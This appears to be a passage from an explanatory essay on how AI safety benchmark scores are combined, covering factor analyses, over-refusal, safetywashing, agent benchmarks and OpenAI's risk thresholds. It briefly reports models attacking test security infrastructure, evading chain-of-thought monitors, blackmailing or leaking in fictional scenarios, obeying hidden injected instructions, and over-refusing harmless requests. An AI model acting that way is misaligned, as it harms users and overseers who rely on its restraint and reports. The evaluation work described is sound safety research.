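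Each of the last two factor names fits only one of the factor's two benchmarks. The study's table describes both Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench as tests of refusal of harmful requests, yet neither is grouped with the other refusal tests. The grouping also misses some relationships between benchmarks. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, although their factors are almost unrelated. The researchers acknowledge that the names only summarise the pattern of loadings and that nobody has validated them as constructs.

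Scores on capability benchmarks vary together much more than scores on safety benchmarks do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models. An average of those ten benchmarks is therefore much easier to justify as a measure of one thing than an average of the eight safety benchmarks.

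### Averaging tests that point in opposite directions

Each benchmark in the safety study gives a higher score for better behaviour. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench that means refusing, and on OR-Bench-Hard it means answering. A model that refuses often therefore tends to score high on the first two and low on the third.

The average correlation among these three benchmarks is −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means more over-refusal, raises it to 0.78. The researchers also tested how closely 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the models' ranking on each composite.

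| Composite | Average correlation | Agreement with the full ranking, using 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| Three refusal benchmarks as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| All eight benchmarks as scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |

If three scores each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 and their average correlation is *r*, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + 2r) / 3). That is 0.46 for the scores as published and 0.92 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. The published scores partly cancel out, so the models' averages are half as far apart as they are with OR-Bench-Hard reversed, and random errors can change the models' order more easily.

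*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the reversal as correcting the composite, which is right if the aim is to measure strictness. But the reversed composite is a poor safety score. A model that refuses everything passes every harmful request and fails every harmless one, so its average on the three benchmarks is 67%. The reversal raises that average to 100% and lowers the average of a model that handles every request correctly from 100% to 67%.

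An evaluator who wants models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones should therefore leave OR-Bench-Hard as it is. The resulting score is formative, so the evaluator has to justify the weight given to each kind of mistake. The researchers are right, though, that the score doesn't show whether a model got it by being strict or helpful.

The negative correlations also don't rule out models doing well on both. A correlation of −0.77 means that two benchmarks share about 59% of their variance, and −0.67 means about 45%. Roughly half the variance in over-refusal is therefore unrelated to how strict a model is on the other test. Some of that is error, but some probably reflects how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a skill that neither a strictness score nor a simple average isolates.

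Reporting the factors separately doesn't require many test items. The researchers built a 25-item test for each factor, and all three together use under 2% of the items. The short tests ranked models left out of the calibration much as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen items did almost as well for refusal strictness (0.90) and contextual harm (0.87), but much worse for truthfulness (0.67).

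### Does the scoring method explain the third factor?

Only two of the eight benchmarks use string matching, and those two make up the contextual-harm factor. If the benchmarks fell at random into one group of four and two pairs, these two would form a pair about 7% of the time. They may group together partly because both give higher scores to models that use certain phrases.

The researchers argue for a separate factor because AdvBench and Health-ORSC don't share the trade-off with over-refusal that the main refusal tests show. But bad scoring could produce the same pattern, because errors weaken a benchmark's correlation with most other tests, while tests that share the errors stay correlated. Results in the appendices suggest that a lenient judge may have affected HarmBench, but the appendices include no test of whether string matching created the third factor.

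Other evidence makes the worry reasonable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 11,622 answers from refusal benchmarks with both a keyword program and a language model. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models scoring a smaller sample had a kappa of 0.86. Using the keyword program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked.

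These results come from different benchmarks and a different list of keywords, so they don't show that the third factor is an artefact. The researchers could test this by scoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language model and HarmBench with string matching. If HarmBench then moved closer to the other two, the scoring method would explain much of the factor.

The judge also affects how stable a score is. When the researchers collected new answers from the same models, a median of 2.8% of scores changed on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier, compared with 25% on TruthfulQA, where a program compares answers with reference texts. The main analysis uses one answer per model and item, so some TruthfulQA results probably reflect luck, although averaging over 817 items reduces the effect.

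### Which models and tests the finding covers

The 192 models range in size from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to systems with about a trillion parameters, and 36 of them are from Alibaba's Qwen family. The list includes small versions of GPT-5 but not the full model. Claude Opus 4 was left out of the comparison across benchmarks because it lacked results on at least one. The pool also contains near-duplicates, including two entries that appear from the researchers' tests to be the same model under different names.

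Mixing weak and strong models can create correlations that exist in neither group. Suppose two tests are unrelated within each group, but the strong models, which make up half the pool, score two standard deviations higher than the weak ones on both. Across the whole pool, the tests correlate at 0.5. If this happened in the study, it would make a single factor look more plausible, so the rejection of a single factor is more convincing. But the correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm might be quite different among frontier models alone.

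The 47% of variance explained by one factor reflects the choice of benchmarks as much as it does the models. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, and another tests over-refusal. If four of eight tests were near-copies of each other and the other four were unrelated to them and to each other, one factor would explain about half the variance. None of the eight measures sycophancy or whether an agent cheats at its tasks, so adding such tests could well produce more factors.

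### Even one refusal benchmark may measure several things

The factor analysis treats each benchmark as a measure of one ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HELM Safety, the five-benchmark suite described earlier, which by then had results for 81 models. Four of its datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of these are saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so nearly all the differences between models come from the fourth, HarmBench, where the average is 67%.

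HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tested how well different statistical models predicted them. The best one-factor model gave the actual results an average probability (geometric mean) of about 72%, while a model with a factor for each kind of request gave them 77%.

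Copyright stands out because whether a model reproduces a song or a book depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that can't recall the text passes without having to refuse. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two factors still predicted better than one, but only slightly, averaging 76% against 75%. A single score may therefore be good enough for many purposes for direct and contextual requests, whose factors correlate at 0.785.

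The researchers also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability. On 13 of the 398 items, one company's models still passed more often than the other's. When the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one item still showed a difference. Models with the same overall score were apparently strict about different things. But the comparison covers only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and these aren't independent because models from one company often share training methods. Matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences between the companies.

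### How reliable is a composite? The scaffolding experiment

Gringras measured how far a composite depends on the conditions of the test. The experiment used six models and four benchmarks: bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and a mix of refusal and over-refusal. Each model answered directly and also inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
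- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer.
- Map-reduce splits a question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the results.

The experiment produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remain in the current analysis. Map-reduce lowered the overall safety rate by 7.3 percentage points, while the other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each. Much of the map-reduce effect may come from lost information, because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split multiple-choice questions into smaller ones.

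Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient, G, for the average across benchmarks and scaffolds. It estimates what share of the differences between models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. In simplified form:

G = M / (M + B/n + S/m + R/(n × m))

M is the variance from consistent differences between models. B is the variance from different models doing better on different benchmarks, after accounting for benchmark difficulty, and S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, *n* is the number of benchmarks and *m* is the number of scaffolds. A G of 1 means that the models' relative scores would stay the same under new conditions, and a G of 0 means that their current scores would not help predict their relative scores under new conditions.

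The first published result was a G of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the post that announced it, concluded that reporting results separately was "a mathematical necessity", at least for these benchmarks.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an interval from 0 to 0.752 is consistent with both a worthless composite and a fairly reliable one. The exact zero also looks more precise than it is. In a small sample, the estimate of M can come out negative, and analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero.

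Gringras has since revised the estimate after finding that 2,000 of the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluding them along with 696 other records. That left Gemini 3 Pro without sycophancy results, so the main calculation now uses five models and gives a G of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. G is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini 3 Pro despite the missing results, and all three intervals include zero.

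The interval is wide mainly because the study covered only five models. To estimate it, Gringras repeatedly drew five models at random from these, allowing repeats, and recalculated G each time. Each draw contains only three or four different models on average, so one unusual model can change G a lot. G was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws.

Gringras now says that the data do not prove the reliability is zero, and that a composite this uncertain shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model. That caution is sound, but in one passage of the revised paper Gringras still calls separate reporting "a necessary statistical consequence of the generalizability interval". The interval shows that more models are needed, but it doesn't show that the separate results are reliable, since each rests on less data than the average.

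More benchmarks would also help if the G of 0.251 is about right. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds. By the formula, reaching 0.8 with the same four scaffolds would take at least 48 benchmarks. These figures apply only if the evaluator wants the score to hold beyond the benchmarks in the composite. If the evaluator instead defines the index as the average of exactly these four benchmarks, a model's strengths and weaknesses across them become part of what the index measures and no longer count as error. Those strengths and weaknesses account for most of the error in the calculation, so G would be well above one-half with the same data.

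The individual results are stronger evidence for separate reporting than the coefficient is. Map-reduce barely changed the average share of answers that resisted sycophancy across five models, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

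## Safety scores that follow general capability

Safety results can also rise together because a model knows more and reasons better, even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how common this is. The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

### Comparing safety benchmarks with a capability score

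They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine. They put the benchmarks on one scale and used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models. This sum is each model's capability score, and it accounts for 70.8% of the variance. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scores 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56.

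Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after converting every safety result so that higher means safer. A Spearman correlation depends only on how the models rank on each measure. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
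|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists an automated jailbreak | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
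| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. The WMDP result in the bottom row is less surprising than it looks because WMDP is a knowledge test with its score reversed, so a model that learns more biology almost has to do worse. The sycophancy result is more informative because flattery isn't a form of knowledge. An average of TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test could stay flat from one generation of models to the next while truthfulness improved and flattery got worse.

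Whether a safety score follows general capability depends on the metric as well as the test. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while model B answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, which in its simplest form averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. Lower is better, so A scores better, but only because it is right more often. Across the chat models, results on the Brier score correlate with accuracy at 0.96, and those on calibration error at only 0.20.

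Later work has found the same problem in BBQ, a widely used bias test. Some BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, so a model that names a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others contain the answer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −0.37 for the questions that lack the information and 0.77 for those that contain the answer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias result for a new commercial model, so a buyer may mistake a reasoning score for a bias score.

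The safety tests that don't follow capability don't all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine benchmarks that don't track capability closely. Many of them barely correlate with each other. The exceptions are three jailbreak tests, which the researchers sensibly averaged into one score.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where the public votes on answers. But that rating is a rough stand-in for capability, as an earlier version of it correlated at 0.62 with the capability score in Ren and colleagues' data.

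### Two answers from one dataset

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's work and labels each one unsafe or benign. The other three test the model as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection), and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

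R-Judge has 301 unsafe records and 270 benign ones. Three rates describe a model's labels:

- Recall: the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.
- Specificity: the share of benign records that it labels benign.
- Balanced accuracy: the average of recall and specificity.

The official score is F1, which combines recall with the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct. The table shows three of the models and a program that always answers "unsafe". The counts for the models are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded rates that Wang and colleagues publish.

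| | Unsafe: caught / missed | Benign: cleared / wrongly flagged | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 167 / 134 | 262 / 8 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 274 / 27 | 165 / 105 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 138 / 163 | 216 / 54 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Always "unsafe" | 301 / 0 | 0 / 270 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlates at +0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while specificity correlates at only +0.16. Whether R-Judge appears merely to repeat capability therefore depends on which figure someone reports. For example, GPT-4.1 is much more capable than Mistral-Nemo and has higher balanced accuracy, but Mistral-Nemo clears more of the benign records and so has higher specificity.

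Wang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that balanced accuracy includes recall and specificity doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because recall alone correlates with MMLU at only +0.40. A model's labels depend both on how well it can tell the records apart and on how readily it raises an alarm. Raising more alarms increases recall and lowers specificity. These effects partly cancel in balanced accuracy, which averages the two, so it mostly reflects how well the model tells the records apart. That ability apparently grows with general knowledge, while readiness to raise an alarm seems to vary for other reasons.

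Specificity is less tied to capability, but that alone doesn't make it a purer measure of safety. A model that labelled every record benign would have a specificity of 1 and miss every unsafe one. F1 has the opposite fault, since the program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Publishing all four counts avoids both problems and lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

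### Why small panels of models mislead

Wang and colleagues also corrected one of their own findings, an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless work and refusing harmful work, which disappeared when they included more models. Among the first seven models, those with high specificity on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

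The formula for a Spearman correlation without ties shows how much one model can matter in a small panel:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose two tests put seven models in the same order, except that the model in first place on one test comes last on the other. That model has a *d* of 6 and each of the others moves by one place, so ρ is 0.25 instead of 1. With 18 models, the same move from first to last gives a ρ of 0.68.

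A small panel of models is also more likely to produce a large correlation by chance. If two tests are unrelated, ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Comparing several pairs of tests makes a chance finding even more likely, as does comparing many models on Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks.

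The 18 models come from only eight companies, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent models would. The correlation ranges from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company is left out. The evidence for a trade-off therefore disappears in the larger panel, but this doesn't show that the two tests are unrelated.

### Agents that are safe because they fail

Low capability can also inflate a safety score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Of the 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm safety score, at 0.89. But only 116 of its 300 outputs on InjecAgent were valid. Its resistance to hidden instructions is 12% if the invalid outputs count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe. Some of its AgentHarm score probably also comes from failing at harmful tasks it attempted.

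A test of ordinary useful work would help to expose this, but most agent benchmarks lack one. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks by how they treat usefulness:

- 24 measure only safety.
- 12 report safety and usefulness separately.
- 3 combine them in one score.
- 1 tests for over-refusal.

On the 24 that measure only safety, an agent that failed every task could get an excellent score. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark's term for this, "security by incompetence", and recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally useful. Tests of chatbots are also beginning to take usefulness into account. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes recent work that counts helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for example when a model explains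 why it can't do what the user wants.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 newer models on four agent benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a harm score of only 4% on AgentHarm, but hidden instructions succeeded against it every time on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the worst harm score on AgentHarm, at 74%, but the best result on AgentDojo, where hidden instructions succeeded 40% of the time. Averaging the two results gives 52% for GPT-5.4 and 57% for Grok, which hides how different the models are. Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents do badly on AgentDojo because they follow every instruction, including the attacker's.

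Overall agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. This is weaker evidence than the individual reversals, because only 11 models had complete results and ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test hardly ranked them.

### When capability makes a model safer

A safety test whose scores correlate with capability may only be measuring capability, as seems to be the case for the BBQ questions that contain their own answers. But greater capability can also make some behaviour safer. An agent that understands its instructions better will delete the wrong file less often, which benefits its owner even if the improvement comes from general capability rather than safety work.

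Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure a real safety property and still correlate with capability. They expect such a property to improve as models do, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. They also warn that these improvements don't mean overall risk is falling, because a more capable model can do more damage if misused. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5, though far more knowledgeable than GPT-2, may deserve a worse safety rating because of what its abilities make possible.

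The correlation can't show which explanation is right. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so scores could correlate with capability across models even if capability had no effect on them. Experiments on a single model give better evidence. If safety training raises the score while capability stays the same, the test measures something more than capability. Researchers can also check whether a model that fails already knew the right answer. Li and colleagues note that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. More knowledge alone is unlikely to fix that.

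A composite safety score should leave out any test that only measures general capability, or the test should be listed with the capability results. Suppose a safety index averages four tests, two of which only measure capability. A new model gains 20 points on each of those two and loses 10 on each of the others. The index rises by 5 points, even though the model did worse on both safety tests.

If capability actually makes the behaviour safer, the test belongs in a composite for buyers, who care how often an agent causes harm and much less about why. A composite meant to show what safety work has achieved should instead use the difference between a model's score and the average for models of similar capability. If that average is 80 and a new model scores 83, buyers should look at the 83 and funders of safety research at the 3-point difference. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Ren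 and several colleagues worked on *Safetywashing*, separates capability and risk on its dashboard, which has different leaderboards for text, vision and risk.

### What partial correlation can settle

Partial correlation estimates how closely two results move together once an analyst has allowed for a third. For safety tests *x* and *y* and capability *c*, the standard formula is:

r(xy, allowing for c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) × r(yc)) / √((1 − r(xc)²) × (1 − r(yc)²))

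If two safety tests each correlate at 0.8 with capability and at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for capability is zero. Capability could then account for all of their agreement.

Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version, with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, to measure capability. AgentHarm still correlated at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models, so general knowledge doesn't explain why the two tests agree. But both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the result supports AgentHarm as a test of such compliance and is little evidence about safety more widely. The 95% interval is also wide, from +0.17 to +0.97.

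The method removes only the effect of capabilities that the analyst has measured. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, so skill with tools or planning could still explain a partial correlation between two agent tests. A partial correlation near zero is also hard to interpret when the sample is small. After the adjustment, none of the safety scores had a detectable link with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but with 18 models, a correlation had to be about 0.62 or stronger for the analysis to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

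Partial correlation also cannot show whether a safety score correlates highly with capability because more capable models are safer or because they only appear safer. If knowledge helps an agent notice danger, adjusting for knowledge removes that real benefit along with any false appearance of safety.

Comparing models of similar capability is simpler and sometimes more useful. Wang and colleagues tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Three models behaved very differently despite similar scores on the knowledge tests. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided both in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

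## Release decisions made risk by risk

Before releasing a model, OpenAI assesses each kind of risk separately, asking whether the model could do serious damage and whether the safeguards are good enough to prevent it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each capability has two thresholds.

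| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
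| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The required response differs by category. A model rated High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model causing harm on its own if OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. A High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security controls. A model rated Critical in any category needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

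OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in two categories. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings for the two models that followed in November.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
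| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

Averaging these ratings, with Critical as 2, High as 1 and anything lower as 0, would give GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 1, the same as a model rated High in all three categories. Only Sol needs Critical safeguards, so OpenAI's staff couldn't tell from the average which safeguards to build.

Other developers also consider risks separately. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports separately on chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment.

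### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that refusals can't hide what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the results and makes a recommendation. It can also ask for deeper studies. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

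On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

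The Critical threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples concern browser software and an operating system. People had to judge whether these examples were enough to meet the threshold, because no single score settled it.

Astra also had good results, but they didn't change the rating. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, the models could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the results had been averaged, these gains could have made up for the cyber result.

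They did count in the next step, when OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. The framework therefore doesn't let a good result in one category make up for a bad one in another, but within a category, good safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability. One safeguard can also make up for another. Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI takes this trend seriously but points out that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

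Crossing a threshold obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, which may include restricting access, but doesn't rule out release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which shows why an outright ban would also hurt defenders.

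### Separate and overall risk in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in final form in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that they must always consider:

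- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Developers must also look for other systemic risks their models may create. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and explain which tiers are acceptable. They may also consider the model's propensities and estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The developer then judges whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error.

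Under the Code, developers also assess whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. A developer should go ahead only if the overall risk and each individual risk are acceptable, and an acceptable overall risk doesn't excuse an unacceptable one in a single area. The Code gives no formula for overall risk, so each developer has to explain how it reached its judgement.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

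### Average and worst-case scores on the open dashboard

The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* organises public test results under the Code's four named risks. It covers 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The researchers reword each item in several ways and place it in a simulated work setting with instructions, documents and earlier messages. They exclude results on the original wording from the final score because a model may have seen those items in training.

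The models score 14 to 37 points lower in the worst-case setting, which uses each item's lowest score across these conditions, than they do on average. Three models have almost the same average but quite different worst-case scores.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Llama is much less consistent than the other two, so a user who gets a safe answer from it has less reason to expect another after rewording the request.

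The 18 models rank in almost the same order on their average and worst-case scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. The choice between the two scores matters much more for deciding which models pass a limit. If the passing score were 50, 16 models would pass on the average and 11 on the worst case.

The worst case also depends on how many conditions the researchers try. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering safely under each of five conditions, it answers safely under all five only 59% of the time. With ten conditions, that falls to 35%. A limit for worst-case scores therefore has to specify the number of conditions. Some of the rewordings may also change the request. In a sample, a human reviewer found that 83% of the changed items still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did.

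### When capability changes the order

The dashboard's adjustable formula can also lower a model's score for being capable. The user chooses *w*, and the capability score *c* comes from a general index of model intelligence:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A second system might score 70 for safety and 20 for capability, compared with 90 and 60 for the system in the earlier example.

| w | Safer, more capable system (s = 90, c = 60) | Less safe, less capable system (s = 70, c = 20) |
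|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 83.0 | 70.9 |
| 0.27 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 74.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

The two scores are equal when (90/70)^(1 − w) = (80/40)^w. Taking logarithms gives *w* = ln(9/7) / (ln(9/7) + ln 2), or about 0.27. The second system overtakes the first when *w* rises above that value.

Either order can be justified, because the first system behaves safely more often but a failure by the second is likely to do less damage. The order here depends on whether *w* is set to 0.2 or 0.3, and no test result can show which value is right.

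The formula also gives a model a higher score for being less capable in general. At *w* = 0.27, cutting the first system's capability from 60 to 50 raises its score as much as improving its safety from 90 to nearly 98. This might be a sensible trade if the model lost skill at hacking, but the score rises just as much if it gets worse at translation. OpenAI's thresholds avoid this problem because each covers a capability linked to a particular kind of harm.

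The researchers usefully show users how much depends on *w*, but they found that users don't always understand what an overall score leaves out. Of 21 people who explored the dashboard, 20 felt they knew whether a high score was good or bad, but only 10 felt they knew what the score does not represent. The researchers warn against using it to certify that a model is safe or complies with the law.

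### Small differences at a threshold

When special safeguards depend on a capability threshold, a model just below it may need none, while a slightly more capable model needs many.

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50% on a test of 20 hacking tasks. A model that would succeed at 45% of such tasks in the long run has a 41% chance of solving ten or more and reaching the limit. A model with a true rate of 55% has a 25% chance of staying below it. If the developer lowers the limit to six tasks, the test will miss the second model less than 1% of the time, but it will flag the first 94% of the time. A safety margin like the one in the EU Code involves this kind of trade-off, and it makes sense when missing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a harmless one.

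After saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI strengthened its controls without waiting for a final decision. This made the change in controls at the Critical threshold less abrupt. Acting early is safer than waiting for certainty, but it leaves more to the company's discretion.

An outside test suggests that the line OpenAI drew between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra wasn't arbitrary. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK AI Security Institute had Sol and the two Astra models attack a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Sol, which OpenAI rated High, never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended, so the result doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside.

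### Who sets the thresholds

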